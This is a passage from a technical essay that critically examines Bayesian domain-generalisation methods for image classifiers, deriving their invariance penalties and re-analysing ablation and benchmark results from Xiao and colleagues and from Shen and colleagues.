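The right-hand side is an average of ordinary comparisons between pairs of domains, so sampled images can estimate it.

This upper bound fits the definition better than the quantity it replaces. Suppose a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.8 for a photo, 0.7 for a painted version and 0.9 for a cartoon. The average of the last two is 0.8, the same as for the photo, so the left-hand side is zero even though the network is not invariant. The right-hand side is about 0.035, and it reaches zero only when the outputs agree in every domain that $q(\zeta)$ can produce.

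The classifier needs another step, because its label probabilities are averages over the classifier weights $\psi$. KL divergence is convex, which means that the divergence between two averages is at most the average of the divergences. With $z$ for the features that enter the classifier,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\psi}[p(y_i|z_i,\psi)]\,\|\,\mathbb{E}_{\psi}[p(y_\zeta|z_\zeta,\psi)]\big) \le \mathbb{E}_{\psi}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y_i|z_i,\psi)\,\|\,p(y_\zeta|z_\zeta,\psi)\big)\big].$$

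The right-hand side passes both images through the same sampled classifier before comparing the predictions, which is a stricter test than comparing the averaged predictions. Suppose one sampled classifier gives "dog" 0.9 for the photo and 0.5 for the sketch, while another gives 0.5 and 0.9. The averaged prediction is 0.7 for both images, so the left-hand side is zero, but the right-hand side is about 0.44. A low right-hand side requires each sampled classifier to give similar predictions for the photo and the sketch, though the classifiers may still disagree with one another about a dog.

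### The classifier penalty and the feature penalty

In each training step, one source domain plays the part of the target. Xiao and colleagues call it the meta-target domain and the remaining $S$ source domains the meta-source domains. For an image $x_t$ from the meta-target domain, the method takes $N$ images of the same class from each meta-source domain. The classifier penalty is

$$P_\psi = \frac{1}{SN}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{q(\psi)}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y_t|z_t,\psi)\,\|\,p(y_s^i|z_s^i,\psi)\big)\big],$$

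and the feature penalty is

$$P_\phi = \frac{1}{SN}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z_t|x_t,\phi)\,\|\,p(z_s^i|x_s^i,\phi)\big).$$

The feature penalty has an exact formula and needs no sampling, because each feature is Gaussian, with a mean and variance calculated as for the neuron in the first section.

The drawback of this convenience is that the feature penalty compares the overall distribution for each image, not what a given weight setting does to both. For example, if a neuron has two weights, each with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.4, its output has the same distribution for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the penalty is zero. But each draw of the weights produces two different outputs, typically about half a unit apart. The feature penalty therefore allows weight settings to treat domains differently if the differences cancel on average, which the classifier penalty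 rules out.

### The full objective and the training loop

The complete loss adds both penalties to the variational objective:

$$-\frac{1}{LM}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log p(y_t|x_t,\psi^{(\ell)},\phi^{(m)}) + \lambda_\psi P_\psi + \lambda_\phi P_\phi + \mathrm{KL}(q(\psi)\,\|\,p(\psi)) + \mathrm{KL}(q(\phi)\,\|\,p(\phi)).$$

$L$ and $M$ are the numbers of sampled settings for the two layers, both ten in the experiments. Training repeats the following steps 10,000 times:

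1. Choose a source domain at random as the meta-target and draw a batch of its images.
2. For each of these images, collect images of the same class from the other source domains, up to 16 per class and domain on PACS and up to four on Office-Home.
3. Pass all the images through ResNet-18, work out the mean and variance of each feature in the $\phi$ layer, and compute the feature penalty.
4. Sample weights for both layers, classify the images, and compute the classifier penalty and the classification loss.
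5. Add the two prior terms and update the network by gradient descent.

In this loop, the meta-target images supply the classification loss and serve as the reference point for the comparisons, while the meta-source images enter only through the penalties. Each source domain serves as the meta-target in turn. The names "meta-target" and "meta-source" come from meta-learning, where a simulated target domain tests what the network has just learned from the others, but this loop has no such test.

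The prior for each weight, which Xiao and colleagues took from Blundell and colleagues, is a mixture of two Gaussians centred on zero:

$$\pi\, N(0, 0.1^2) + (1-\pi)\, N(0, 1.5^2), \qquad \pi = 0.5.$$

The narrow component favours weights very close to zero, while the wide one allows a few large weights. Under this mixture, the density at a weight of 1 is about a twentieth of the density at 0. With the narrow component alone, the ratio would be about $e^{-50}$, which effectively rules out such a weight.

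The penalty coefficient $\lambda_\psi$ is 100, while $\lambda_\phi$ is 0.1 in the main text and 1 in the supplement. With cartoons as the target domain, very small coefficients lowered target accuracy more than validation accuracy, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as overfitting to the source domains. Very large coefficients lowered both.

The prior terms in the objective cannot be right as printed. They are summed over roughly 266,000 weights, so even 0.5 per weight would total about 130,000, whereas random guessing among seven classes gives a classification loss of only 1.95. Implementations normally divide the prior terms by the number of training examples or batches. Training presumably used a similar factor, but the paper does not give one. This factor also affects the invariance penalty, because it helps determine how wide the weight distributions become.

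### What uncertainty adds to the feature penalty

Consider one feature whose distribution has mean $m_t$ and variance $v_t$ for the meta-target image, and mean $m_s$ and variance $v_s$ for a meta-source image. If both variances equal $v$, the KL divergence is

$$\frac{(m_t - m_s)^2}{2v}.$$

This is the squared distance of a deterministic penalty, divided by twice the variance. A gap of 1 between the means gives a penalty of 2 when the standard deviation is 0.5 and 0.5 when it is 1, so the same gap is penalised less when the network is less certain of the feature.

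If the variance were the same fixed number for every feature and every image, it would add nothing, because the coefficient $\lambda_\phi$ could absorb it. The method can differ from a deterministic penalty only because the variances are learned. Features with lower variance then have to match more closely across domains.

When the variances are unequal, the divergence becomes

$$\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{v_s}{v_t} + \frac{v_t + (m_t - m_s)^2}{2v_s} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

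For the neuron of the first section, the output had mean 0.8 and variance 0.20 for the dog photo, and mean 0.4 and variance 1.48 for the dog sketch. The penalty depends on which of them is the meta-target:

| Meta-target | Penalty | Penalty if the means were equal |
|---|---|---|
| Photo | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Sketch | 2.60 | 2.20 |

Nearly all of the penalty comes from the variances. It is larger when the sketch is the meta-target because KL divergence is large when a narrow distribution is used to approximate a wide one. Training includes both orders, since the source domains take turns as the meta-target.

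The unequal-variance formula therefore pushes the network to be equally uncertain about the photo and the sketch. I think this requirement may be the main novelty of the feature penalty.

It is also in tension with the reason for using weight uncertainty, which was to make the neuron less confident about the sketch. Equal confidence is a reasonable aim among the source domains, where the network has labels for both images. But the objective does nothing to ensure that a network trained this way still becomes less certain on a domain it has never seen.

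Learned variances also let training lower the penalty by making the weights noisier instead of bringing the means together. Raising both variances from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts the penalty for a 0.4 gap between the means from 0.4 to 0.1. The classification loss limits this, because noisy features are harder to classify, but a low feature penalty does not by itself show that the domains are aligned.

### Another version of the image, or another image of the class

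The definition compares an image with its own transformed version, but PACS has no sketch of the particular dog in a photo, so during training Xiao and colleagues approximated $x_\zeta$ with other images of the same class. The meta-source images for a photo of a sitting beagle might be a cartoon poodle and a painting of a running greyhound.

This turns the definition into class-wise alignment, the same target that Motiian and colleagues set for their deterministic loss. Class-wise alignment constrains the features much more than the definition does. The definition lets the network keep a dog's breed and pose, as long as the change of style preserves them, but the feature penalty pushes the network to discard both. The substitution does less harm to the classifier, since all dogs should get the label "dog", although it pushes the network to be as confident about a half-hidden dog as about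 a clear one.

Rotated MNIST would have allowed a direct test of the definition, because its five source domains are the same 2,000 digits at five angles, so the exact rotated versions of every training image were available. Xiao and colleagues described the same-class procedure for that dataset as well. Comparing exact pairs with same-class pairs there would have shown how much the approximation reduces performance.

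### Matching samples and matching distributions

The main argument against deterministic alignment is that it matches individual samples, which may not represent their domains. Xiao and colleagues illustrated this with two clouds of points, one per domain. A deterministic penalty pulls together one point from each cloud and can leave the clouds far apart, while a probabilistic penalty moves the clouds themselves closer.

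But a cloud in this picture shows how features vary across many dog photos, while the distribution $p(z_t|x_t,\phi)$ in the penalty shows how the feature of one photo varies with the weights. The variance of this distribution depends on that photo and on the standard deviations of the weights, and nothing in the method ties it to the variety of dog photos. The feature penalty still compares images in pairs, with a distribution in place of a single feature vector for each image.

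A deterministic penalty is also less blind to distributions than the picture suggests, because it averages over many pairs. If $a$ is the feature of a random dog photo and $b$ that of a random dog sketch, then

$$\mathbb{E}(a-b)^2 = (\text{difference in means})^2 + \mathrm{Var}(a) + \mathrm{Var}(b).$$

Reducing the average squared distance brings the class means together, but this penalty stays positive even when the two clouds coincide. If both clouds have the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.5, the average squared distance is still 0.5, and the only way to bring it to zero is to shrink each class to a point. The feature penalty of Xiao and colleagues has the same defect, since with equal variances it is the same average divided by $2v$.

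The argument is stronger for small batches, where a handful of images may represent a domain badly and the added width makes the penalty less sensitive to small differences between the images. It is weakest for the classifier, because a deterministic classifier already outputs a distribution over labels. The classifier penalty averages, over sampled weights, the same KL divergence that could be computed from a single setting of the weights.

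### The deterministic version

The deterministic penalties used for comparison in the ablation therefore matter, but the paper describes them only briefly, as minimising the distance between deterministic samples. Xiao and colleagues gave no formula for the distance and no separate coefficients, but promised to release their code. They described the loss of Motiian and colleagues as an L2 distance between deterministic features, so a squared distance is a natural guess for the feature layer. For the classifier, either a squared distance or a KL divergence between label probabilities would fit the description.

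Setting the weight variances to zero in the Bayesian feature penalty does not recover the deterministic one, because $(m_t-m_s)^2/2v$ grows without limit as $v$ shrinks whenever the means differ. The deterministic version therefore needs its own formula and its own coefficient. With equal variances, the Bayesian penalty at $\lambda_\phi = 0.1$ equals a squared distance with coefficient 5 if the standard deviation is 0.1, and 0.05 if it is 1. If the deterministic runs reused 0.1, the Bayesian penalty would be 50 times as strong as the deterministic one in the first case and half as strong in the second. A difference in accuracy might then reflect the strength of the penalty rather than its probabilistic form.

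### Other ways to combine the two ideas

Adding the penalties changes what the distribution $q$ approximates. Without them, training brings $q$ as close as it can to the weight posterior. The classifier penalty is an average over sampled weights, so including it has the same effect as multiplying the prior by $\exp(-\lambda_\psi \times \text{penalty})$. The modified prior depends on the training images and favours classifiers that treat domains alike. The feature penalty can't be treated as part of the prior in this way, because it depends on the means and variances of $q$ and not on individual weight settings. The resulting distribution over weights may be useful, but it is not a posterior in the strict sense.

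In *Bayesian Domain Invariant Learning via Posterior Generalization of Parameter Distributions*, Shen, Pan and colleagues (2023) similarly argue that most Bayesian methods for domain generalisation align feature distributions and treat the Bayesian network as a tool, even though its principle is the posterior over weights. Their method drops the alignment penalty. It assumes that each domain consists of invariant information and independent domain-specific information. Under this assumption, averaging the posteriors over possible domain-specific information gives the posterior conditioned only on the invariant information. In practice, the method fits a Gaussian to the weights for each source domain and averages these distributions.

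Suppose a weight has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of three domains. If its mean is 0.5 in all three, the combined distribution is the same as each domain's. If the means are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, the combined mean is still 0.5 but the standard deviation rises to 0.34. Disagreement between domains thus becomes uncertainty about the weight, which uses the posterior more directly than a penalty on features does. This works only if each weight has the same function in every domain's network, so Shen and colleagues started all the networks from one trained model and kept the learning rate low. They also used a single deterministic classifier for all domains.

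Lin (2022), in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization*, kept the IRM penalty but estimated it from a posterior distribution over classifiers instead of a single classifier. This estimate is much less prone to overfitting, and the method outperformed existing IRM methods on four datasets.

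## What the PACS ablation shows

An ablation adds or removes parts of a method separately to measure what each contributes. In their PACS ablation, Xiao and colleagues varied the top two layers of their ResNet-18, the classifier and the feature layer. Each layer could be ordinary, Bayesian, ordinary with a deterministic invariance penalty, or Bayesian with the probabilistic penalty. The table gives mean accuracy over the four targets, in per cent, with the reported spreads.

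| Classifier | Ordinary features | Bayesian features | Features with deterministic invariance | Bayesian features with invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.28 ±0.42 | 82.02 ±0.26 | 82.94 ±0.53 | 83.71 ±0.65 |
| Bayesian | 81.93 ±0.22 | 83.54 ±0.34 | – | 84.14 ±0.41 |
| Deterministic invariance | 82.46 ±0.67 | – | 83.39 ±0.52 | 84.40 ±0.45 |
| Bayesian with invariance | 84.11 ±0.39 | – | – | 85.45 ±0.24 |

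The 84.14 and 84.40 come from the supplement and are for mixed settings, which treat the two layers differently. Xiao and colleagues also wrote there that the two combinations missing from the bottom row both beat the 84.11 from treating the classifier alone, but their table omits the figures.

Every variant beat the ordinary network's average accuracy of 80.28%. The complete method had the highest accuracy on each of the four styles and on average, at 85.45%. Applying both techniques to only the classifier, which has about 3,600 weights, achieved 74% of the full gain, reaching 84.11%. This was higher than the accuracy of either technique alone applied to both layers.

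### Uncertainty and invariance as two factors

The ablation can be analysed as a crossed design, in which weight uncertainty and invariance each appear alone and then together. These are the gains over the ordinary network, in points:

| Layers treated | Uncertainty alone | Deterministic invariance alone | Sum of the two | Both together | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 1.65 | 2.18 | 3.83 | 3.83 | 0.00 |
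| Features | 1.74 | 2.66 | 4.40 | 3.43 | −0.97 |
| Both layers | 3.26 | 3.11 | 6.37 | 5.17 | −1.20 |

When applied to both layers, uncertainty alone and deterministic invariance alone perform about equally on this benchmark with this network, scoring 83.54 ±0.34 and 83.39 ±0.52 respectively.

The gains from weight uncertainty and the invariance penalty partly overlap. Weight uncertainty adds 3.26 points to a network without the penalty and 2.06 points to one with it. The penalty adds 3.11 points to a deterministic network and 1.91 points to a Bayesian one.

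Some overlap is expected, because a more accurate network has fewer errors left to correct. To allow for this, we can assume that each remedy removes a fixed share of the remaining errors. Uncertainty alone removes 16.5% of the ordinary network's errors and deterministic invariance alone removes 15.8%. If those shares held when the two were combined, the error rate would fall from 19.72% to 13.86%. It fell to 14.55%, so the overlap is smaller on this scale but still there. The remaining overlap is plausibly because both remedies stop the top layers from fitting the source images too closely, and so correct some of the same mistakes.

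However, the ablation does not vary weight uncertainty and the penalty independently. Adding uncertainty to a penalised network also changes the penalty from a distance between single outputs to a KL divergence between distributions. No setting has Bayesian weights and a deterministic penalty on the same layer. The 2.06 points could therefore come from the weight distribution, the new form of penalty, or both. The main argument for the method is that the probabilistic penalty is better than the deterministic one. Training a Bayesian network with a deterministic penalty computed at its mean weights would have tested this directly.

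### The word "synergistic"

Xiao and colleagues claim in their abstract that the Bayesian treatment has "synergistic benefits" when the network learns invariant features and classifiers jointly. They also use "synergy" when discussing their results, to describe the combination of Bayesian inference with probabilistic invariant learning.

The averages do not show synergy, in the sense of a combined gain larger than the sum of the separate gains, either between uncertainty and invariance or between layers. The gains from uncertainty and invariance add up exactly in the classifier, but the combined gain is smaller than their sum in the other two comparisons. The shortfall is larger across layers. The complete treatment gains 3.83 points in the classifier alone and 3.43 in the feature layer alone, a sum of 7.26, but only 5.17 when applied to both.

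Most of the overlap between the gains from the classifier and the features seems to come from the invariance penalties. Uncertainty alone gains 1.65 points in the classifier, 1.74 in the features and 3.26 in both, which is nearly additive. Deterministic invariance gains 2.18, 2.66 and 3.11 respectively, which is well short of additive. This makes sense because a network whose features already match across domains will also give similar predictions across them, so the classifier penalty adds less.

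In one exception among the mixed settings, the combined gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains. When the feature layer already has the complete treatment, a Bayesian classifier adds 0.43 points, a deterministically invariant classifier adds 0.69, and a Bayesian invariant classifier adds 1.74. The excess of 0.62 points is smaller than the combined spread of the four averages, about 0.9, so it could be noise. The ablation supports the claim that the combination is best, but not the stronger claim of synergy.

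### Single domains

The average hides large differences between styles. The next table covers the four settings that treat both layers alike.

| Target | Ordinary | Bayesian | Deterministic invariance | Bayesian with invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 92.85 | 93.83 | 94.12 | 95.97 |
| Art painting | 75.12 | 82.13 | 80.52 | 83.92 |
| Cartoon | 77.44 | 79.18 | 80.39 | 81.61 |
| Sketch | 75.72 | 79.03 | 78.53 | 80.31 |

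Bayesian weight uncertainty is more accurate than deterministic invariant learning by 1.61 percentage points on paintings (about 33 images) and 0.50 on sketches (about 20), but less accurate by 1.21 points on cartoons (about 28) and 0.29 on photos (about five). These differences nearly cancel, so the two methods almost tie on average, and a benchmark with a different mix of styles could have favoured either one.

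The evidence for combining uncertainty with invariance is much more consistent, and is probably the best in the ablation. On every style, the complete method beats uncertainty alone by 1.28 to 2.43 points and deterministic invariance alone by 1.22 to 3.40 points.

Paintings account for three-quarters of the amount by which the combined gain falls short of the sum of the separate gains. On paintings, uncertainty alone adds 7.01 points, deterministic invariance alone adds 5.40, and the two together add 8.80. On photos, the two together add 3.12 points, more than the sum of their separate gains of 0.98 and 1.27.

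The exact additivity in the classifier is also a coincidence of averaging. On cartoons, a Bayesian classifier gains 0.76 points and a deterministically invariant one gains 0.59, while a Bayesian invariant classifier gains 3.23, well above the sum. On paintings, the separate gains are 2.76 and 4.91, and the combined gain is 6.13, which is below the sum. These differences happen to cancel out in the average.

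Xiao and colleagues explained the results with t-SNE plots, which show a network's features as points and try to keep similar images close together. With paintings as the target domain, they saw that Bayesian layers spread the classes further apart. A deterministic penalty clustered horses from the source domains but left some painted horses outside the cluster, which they interpreted as overfitting to the sources. With the probabilistic penalty, the painted horses mixed better with the source horses.

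That explanation is reasonable, but the plots are weak support for it. t-SNE does not reliably preserve distances between clusters, so a wider gap in the plot may not mean a wider gap between the features. The plots also use paintings as the target, the style on which Bayesian layers gained most. Cartoons, on which deterministic invariance did better than uncertainty, would have been a harder test.

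### A third layer and a different prior

If weight uncertainty helps in two layers, it might help more in three. Xiao and colleagues added another Bayesian layer to the feature extractor of the complete method and tested it with and without the probabilistic penalty:

| Third layer | Photo | Art painting | Cartoon | Sketch | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.97 | 83.92 | 81.61 | 80.31 | 85.45 ±0.24 |
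| Bayesian | 95.69 | 83.28 | 82.06 | 81.00 | 85.51 ±0.13 |
| Bayesian with invariance | 95.72 | 82.33 | 81.10 | 80.67 | 84.96 ±0.34 |

The Bayesian layer raised the mean by 0.06 points, too little to distinguish from noise, while the extra computation per image rose from 2.98 million to 32.42 million operations. Making the layer invariant lowered the mean by 0.55 points relative to a Bayesian layer without the penalty. Xiao and colleagues suggested that too much invariance learning discards useful information from the features. The drop is only about one and a half times the combined spread, but their explanation is consistent with a penalty that also discards details unrelated to style.

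The choice of prior had a much larger effect. Xiao and colleagues compared the complete method's mixture of a narrow and a wide Gaussian with a standard Gaussian:

| Prior | Photo | Art painting | Cartoon | Sketch | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | 95.17 | 81.95 | 79.41 | 77.88 | 83.61 ±0.12 |
| Mixture | 95.97 | 83.92 | 81.61 | 80.31 | 85.45 ±0.24 |

With the standard prior, the complete method is 0.22 points ahead of deterministic invariance applied to both layers, which needs no weight distribution. It is behind on cartoons (79.41 against 80.39) and sketches (77.88 against 78.53). With the mixture prior, the lead is 2.06 points, so 1.84 points of it depend on that prior.

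Both priors pull weights towards zero, with a strength given by the slope of the log density. At a weight of 0.1, the pull is about 9 under the mixture and 0.1 under the standard Gaussian, but at a weight of 1 it is 0.44 and 1 respectively. The mixture therefore presses small weights close to zero and leaves large ones freer, so at least some of the benefit credited to uncertainty may come from a well-chosen regulariser. Xiao and colleagues did not report results for the Bayesian network without a penalty under the standard prior, so it is unclear whether uncertainty alone depends on the mixture as heavily as the complete method does.

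### Results on the other datasets

Xiao and colleagues also tested the complete method on Office-Home and on rotated versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. For the rotated datasets, they trained on 2,000 digits or 10,000 clothing images, each turned by 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° and 75°, and used 0° and 90° as the targets. The table compares the method's target accuracy with that of the ordinary network and the best of the published methods they listed. It also includes PACS.

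| Dataset | Ordinary network | Complete method | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 80.28 | 85.45 ±0.24 | 85.15 |
| Office-Home | 62.55 | 66.42 ±0.18 | 65.63 |
| Rotated MNIST | 93.5 | 96.5 ±0.08 | 94.7 |
| Rotated Fashion-MNIST | 76.9 | 83.5 ±0.63 | 78.0 |

The gains over the ordinary network are consistent and largest where that network did badly. On Office-Home, accuracy rose from 54.84% to 61.81% on the art domain and from 72.40% to 74.27% on product shots. The lead over other methods is small on the two benchmarks of photographs and drawings. A method that trains on extra generated images did better on Office-Home's product shots and ordinary photos.

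None of these tests separates the effect of uncertainty from that of invariance. The improvement might come entirely from the Bayesian layers on one dataset and entirely from the penalty on another. On the rotated datasets, some of the improvement is also unrelated to domain shift, because accuracy at the training angles rose too, from 98.4% to 99.0% for digits and from 89.6% to 91.5% for clothing. A classifier that is better at those angles should also do somewhat better at 0° and 90°. Only the PACS results support the claim that the two remedies work together.

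### How much weight the spreads can bear

Whether a difference of one or two points means anything depends on the ± figures. Xiao and colleagues did not define them or give the number of runs in their description of the experiments. The figures could be standard deviations over runs, standard errors or confidence intervals.

The reported spreads are also inconsistent. If the four style accuracies and their mean come from the same runs, the spread of the mean cannot exceed the average of the four spreads. But for the ordinary network, that average is 0.36 and the reported spread of the mean is 0.42. For a classifier with deterministic invariance, the numbers are 0.63 and 0.67. At least two of the spreads must therefore come from different runs or a different calculation.

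The cautious assumption is that every ± is a standard error and the settings are independent. The complete method then beats uncertainty alone by 1.91 ±0.42 points and deterministic invariance alone by 2.06 ±0.57, so its advantage holds. Uncertainty alone and deterministic invariance alone differ by 0.15 ±0.62. The complete method's gain is 1.20 ±0.79 points less than the sum of the two separate gains, which could be chance. If each ± is instead a standard deviation over five runs, the error on this shortfall drops to about 0.35, and it becomes fairly clear that the two gains overlap.

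Even correct spreads would capture only the variation between repeated runs of the same training, not variation from the choice of hyperparameters or benchmark. Four styles from a single dataset are a small sample of possible domain shifts, and across them the gap between uncertainty and deterministic invariance ranged from 1.61 points in favour of uncertainty to 1.21 points against it.

### The baseline and the extra layer

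The ordinary network's 80.28% is below the PACS average of each of the ten published methods in the comparison, although the weakest of them is only 0.23 points ahead. That is not obviously poor for a ResNet-18, since DomainBed's 85.5% came from a ResNet-50, and the smaller network scored about five points lower on average there.

The ordinary network did worse than all ten methods on photos and paintings, but better than seven of them on sketches. Uncertainty and invariance each produced their largest gains on paintings, where those gains also overlapped most. A stronger baseline on paintings would shrink both separate gains and probably much of the overlap.

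Another problem is that the ordinary baseline network may not have had the feature layer. The parameter and operation counts suggest that this layer was added to ResNet-18. The second Bayesian layer adds about 0.53 million parameters, twice as many as making an existing 512-by-512 layer Bayesian would add.

If so, every setting with a treated feature layer also has one more layer than the baseline. The ablation lacks a control with the extra layer but no uncertainty or penalty. If this control scored 1.2 points above the baseline, the gains from uncertainty and invariance in both layers would each be 1.2 points smaller, and their sum would equal the gain from using both methods, as it does in the classifier. If the extra layer hurt accuracy instead, the true overlap would be larger than it appears. The comparisons that change only the classifier avoid this problem, so they are the cleanest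 part of the design.

### Tuning

Xiao and colleagues searched over three settings of the complete method that the baseline lacks: the two penalty coefficients and the share of each Gaussian in the prior. They trained with a learning rate of 0.0001 and described no comparable search for the ordinary network, or separate coefficients for the deterministic penalties. To avoid such unequal tuning, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave every algorithm the same number of random settings, and Shen and colleagues later used that protocol. Tuning the complete method and then removing parts favours the complete method, because the remaining parts keep values chosen for the complete one.

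Xiao and colleagues' search also involved a target domain, cartoons. Their supplement plots validation and target accuracy against each of the three settings. They report choosing the penalty coefficients by validation accuracy, which is legitimate. For the prior, they write that equal shares performed best on cartoons, so they used this value in all other experiments. If "performed best" refers to target accuracy, the cartoon result benefited from test data.

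Cartoons are also the only PACS style on which the complete method beat all ten published methods (81.61% against 80.38% for the next best), and the style with the strongest synergy in the classifier. Both could be coincidences, since the complete method beat its ablated versions on the other three styles too, but the cartoon column is the least trustworthy part of the table.

The coefficient of the feature penalty is also uncertain. The main text and the supplement give values that differ tenfold, and it is unclear from the paper which one was used in the ablation.

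### Comparisons that are missing

The Bayesian networks differ from the ordinary one in two ways. During training they add noise to the weights and pull them towards a prior, and at test time they average predictions over many sampled sets of weights. The training changes could improve accuracy without the averaging. The ablation does not test each Bayesian network with its weights fixed at their means, which would have shown how much of the 3.26-point gain needs averaging. This is a significant omission because the argument for a weight posterior is mainly about averaging.

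The ablation also lacks a deep ensemble, the obvious competitor to any single-basin Bayesian method. Averaging five separately trained ordinary networks would take about five times as much compute at test time, whereas the two Bayesian layers add almost none. But if such an ensemble also gained three points on PACS, the result for uncertainty alone would be weak evidence for Bayesian layers in particular. The corresponding comparison for the complete method would be an ensemble trained with a deterministic penalty.

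These results are all accuracies. Xiao and colleagues show some images that the complete method misclassified while still giving the correct label a high probability, and they credit this to uncertainty and invariance learning. But they do not report the ordinary network's probabilities for the same images or measure calibration over the whole target domain, so these examples cannot show that the complete method's probabilities are better.

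## Bayesian and deterministic methods under one protocol

In the PACS ablation, weight uncertainty and deterministic invariance performed almost equally, each about three points above ordinary training. But the ablation used only one benchmark and settings chosen for the combined method. Two years later Shen and colleagues ran a broader comparison, mainly to show the value of their own method, posterior generalisation (PTG). They reran fifteen published algorithms and a plain Bayesian network under DomainBed's rules on PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita. They did not rerun the method of Xiao and colleagues, so the comparison cannot confirm the ablation's best-performing method. It does show how uncertainty and invariance penalties compare with the same tuning on more than one kind of shift.

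### One network and one tuning budget

Every algorithm started from the same ResNet-18 with ImageNet weights. Shen and colleagues tried five random hyperparameter settings per algorithm, with five random seeds for each. They chose the best setting by DomainBed's training-domain validation, which doesn't use the target domain. The reported accuracy is the mean over the five seeds at that setting, and the ± figure is the standard deviation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had tried 20 settings. Shen and colleagues' smaller search probably hurts IRM most, because its results vary widely with the penalty coefficient.

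The Bayesian network uses mean-field variational inference. To save computation, Shen and colleagues first trained an ordinary network and used it to set the Bayesian network's prior. This prior depends on the training data and probably keeps the weight distribution close to the ERM solution. So the experiment tests whether uncertainty around an ERM solution helps, which is a narrower question than whether a full weight posterior would.

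The table gives target accuracy in per cent for the methods that matter most here.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.8 ±1.2 | 75.7 ±0.2 | 58.9 ±1.0 | 41.7 ±1.5 | 64.0 |
| Bayesian network trained by ERM | 81.3 ±0.3 | 74.0 ±0.7 | 59.2 ±0.7 | 40.9 ±0.6 | 63.9 |
| CORAL | 81.2 ±0.5 | 75.4 ±0.6 | 61.9 ±0.2 | 38.7 ±3.1 | 64.3 |
| V-REx | 81.2 ±0.3 | 74.4 ±1.7 | 59.1 ±0.3 | 37.4 ±0.5 | 63.0 |
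| IRM | 78.9 ±1.2 | 73.6 ±1.4 | 49.7 ±4.8 | 32.2 ±3.4 | 58.6 |
| Bayesian IRM | 81.1 ±0.4 | 74.7 ±1.3 | 59.3 ±0.3 | 38.9 ±1.1 | 63.5 |
| PTG-Lite | 83.0 ±0.3 | 75.9 ±0.3 | 60.9 ±0.0 | 44.9 ±0.4 | 66.2 |
| PTG | 83.7 ±0.1 | 76.1 ±0.5 | 61.6 ±0.4 | 44.7 ±1.2 | 66.5 |

CORAL had the highest average of the fifteen published algorithms, and it beat ERM by 0.3 points. The plain Bayesian network tied with ERM.

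### What PACS alone would have suggested

The near-tie in the averages hides gains and losses on individual datasets:

| Dataset | Bayesian network minus ERM | CORAL minus ERM |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | +1.5 | +1.4 |
| VLCS | −1.7 | −0.3 |
| Office-Home | +0.3 | +3.0 |
| Terra Incognita | −0.8 | −3.0 |
| Mean of the four | −0.2 | +0.3 |

The PACS results look like the ablation, with gains half as large. Weight uncertainty and a good invariance penalty both help, by the same amount, but the other three benchmarks don't support the conclusion that both methods work. Weight uncertainty loses 1.7 points on VLCS, about five times the standard error for five runs. CORAL gains three points on Office-Home and loses three on Terra Incognita. Different animals may appear at different camera locations, in which case matching overall feature statistics between locations would be wrong. The Terra Incognita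 result is also the noisiest in the table, so the loss could be smaller than it looks.

Even the gain on PACS is narrow. It comes from a single style:

| PACS target | ERM | Bayesian network | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 94.4 | 93.6 | −0.8 |
| Art painting | 79.0 | 79.2 | +0.2 |
| Cartoon | 74.3 | 73.9 | −0.4 |
| Sketch | 71.4 | 78.6 | +7.2 |

In the ablation of Xiao and colleagues, weight uncertainty added seven points on paintings. Here it adds 0.2 points on paintings and seven on sketches. Both large gains came on the ordinary network's worst style, which was paintings in the ablation and is sketches here. ERM's accuracy on sketches also varied a lot between seeds, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Weight uncertainty seems to improve unusually poor results more than it adds a general ability to handle new styles. Several deterministic methods also improved accuracy on sketches.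 CORAL reached 75.2%, and SelfReg, which pulls together the features of same-class images, reached 77.8%.

Shen and colleagues repeated the comparison in two other ways. In one they chose settings by accuracy on a held-out source domain. In the other they used ResNet-50. These are the averages over the four datasets:

| Setting | ERM | Bayesian network | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, validation on source images | 64.0 | 63.9 | 64.3 |
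| ResNet-18, validation on a held-out source domain | 66.6 | 67.2 | 68.8 |
| ResNet-50, validation on source images | 68.9 | 69.0 | 70.3 |

The Bayesian network is never more than 0.6 points ahead of ERM, and CORAL beats the Bayesian network every time. The two extra comparisons are less reliable than the main one. The ResNet-50 figures for ERM and CORAL come from other papers, so the tuning was not equal. The held-out-domain figures are odd because Shen and colleagues wrote that each network trained on only two source domains, yet ERM's accuracy on Office-Home rose from 58.9% to 65.5%. Less training data should not add six points, and 65.5% is close to the larger network's 66.5%. I would put little weight on that row.

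Another reason for caution is that a weak result for the plain Bayesian network supported the paper's argument that Bayesian learning needs PTG to reach its potential. Shen and colleagues published no separate tuning details for the plain network, so it is unclear whether it was tuned fairly. They also compared only accuracy, so the plain network and ERM could still differ in calibration despite their tie.

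### One posterior per domain, then the average

PTG, as described earlier, assumes that a domain's data split into invariant information $D^c$ and independent domain-specific information $D^v$. Shen and colleagues proved that

$$p(w|D^c) = \mathbb{E}_{p(D^v)}\big[p(w|D^c, D^v)\big].$$

This is the law of total probability. Because the two parts are independent, knowing $D^c$ does not change the distribution of $D^v$, so averaging over all possible values of $D^v$ removes it from the posterior. Nobody can observe $D^c$ or $D^v$ separately, so PTG treats the $N$ source domains as $N$ samples of the domain-specific part. It fits a Gaussian approximation $q_i(w)$ to the posterior for each domain and averages the densities:

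$$p(w|D^c) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(w).$$

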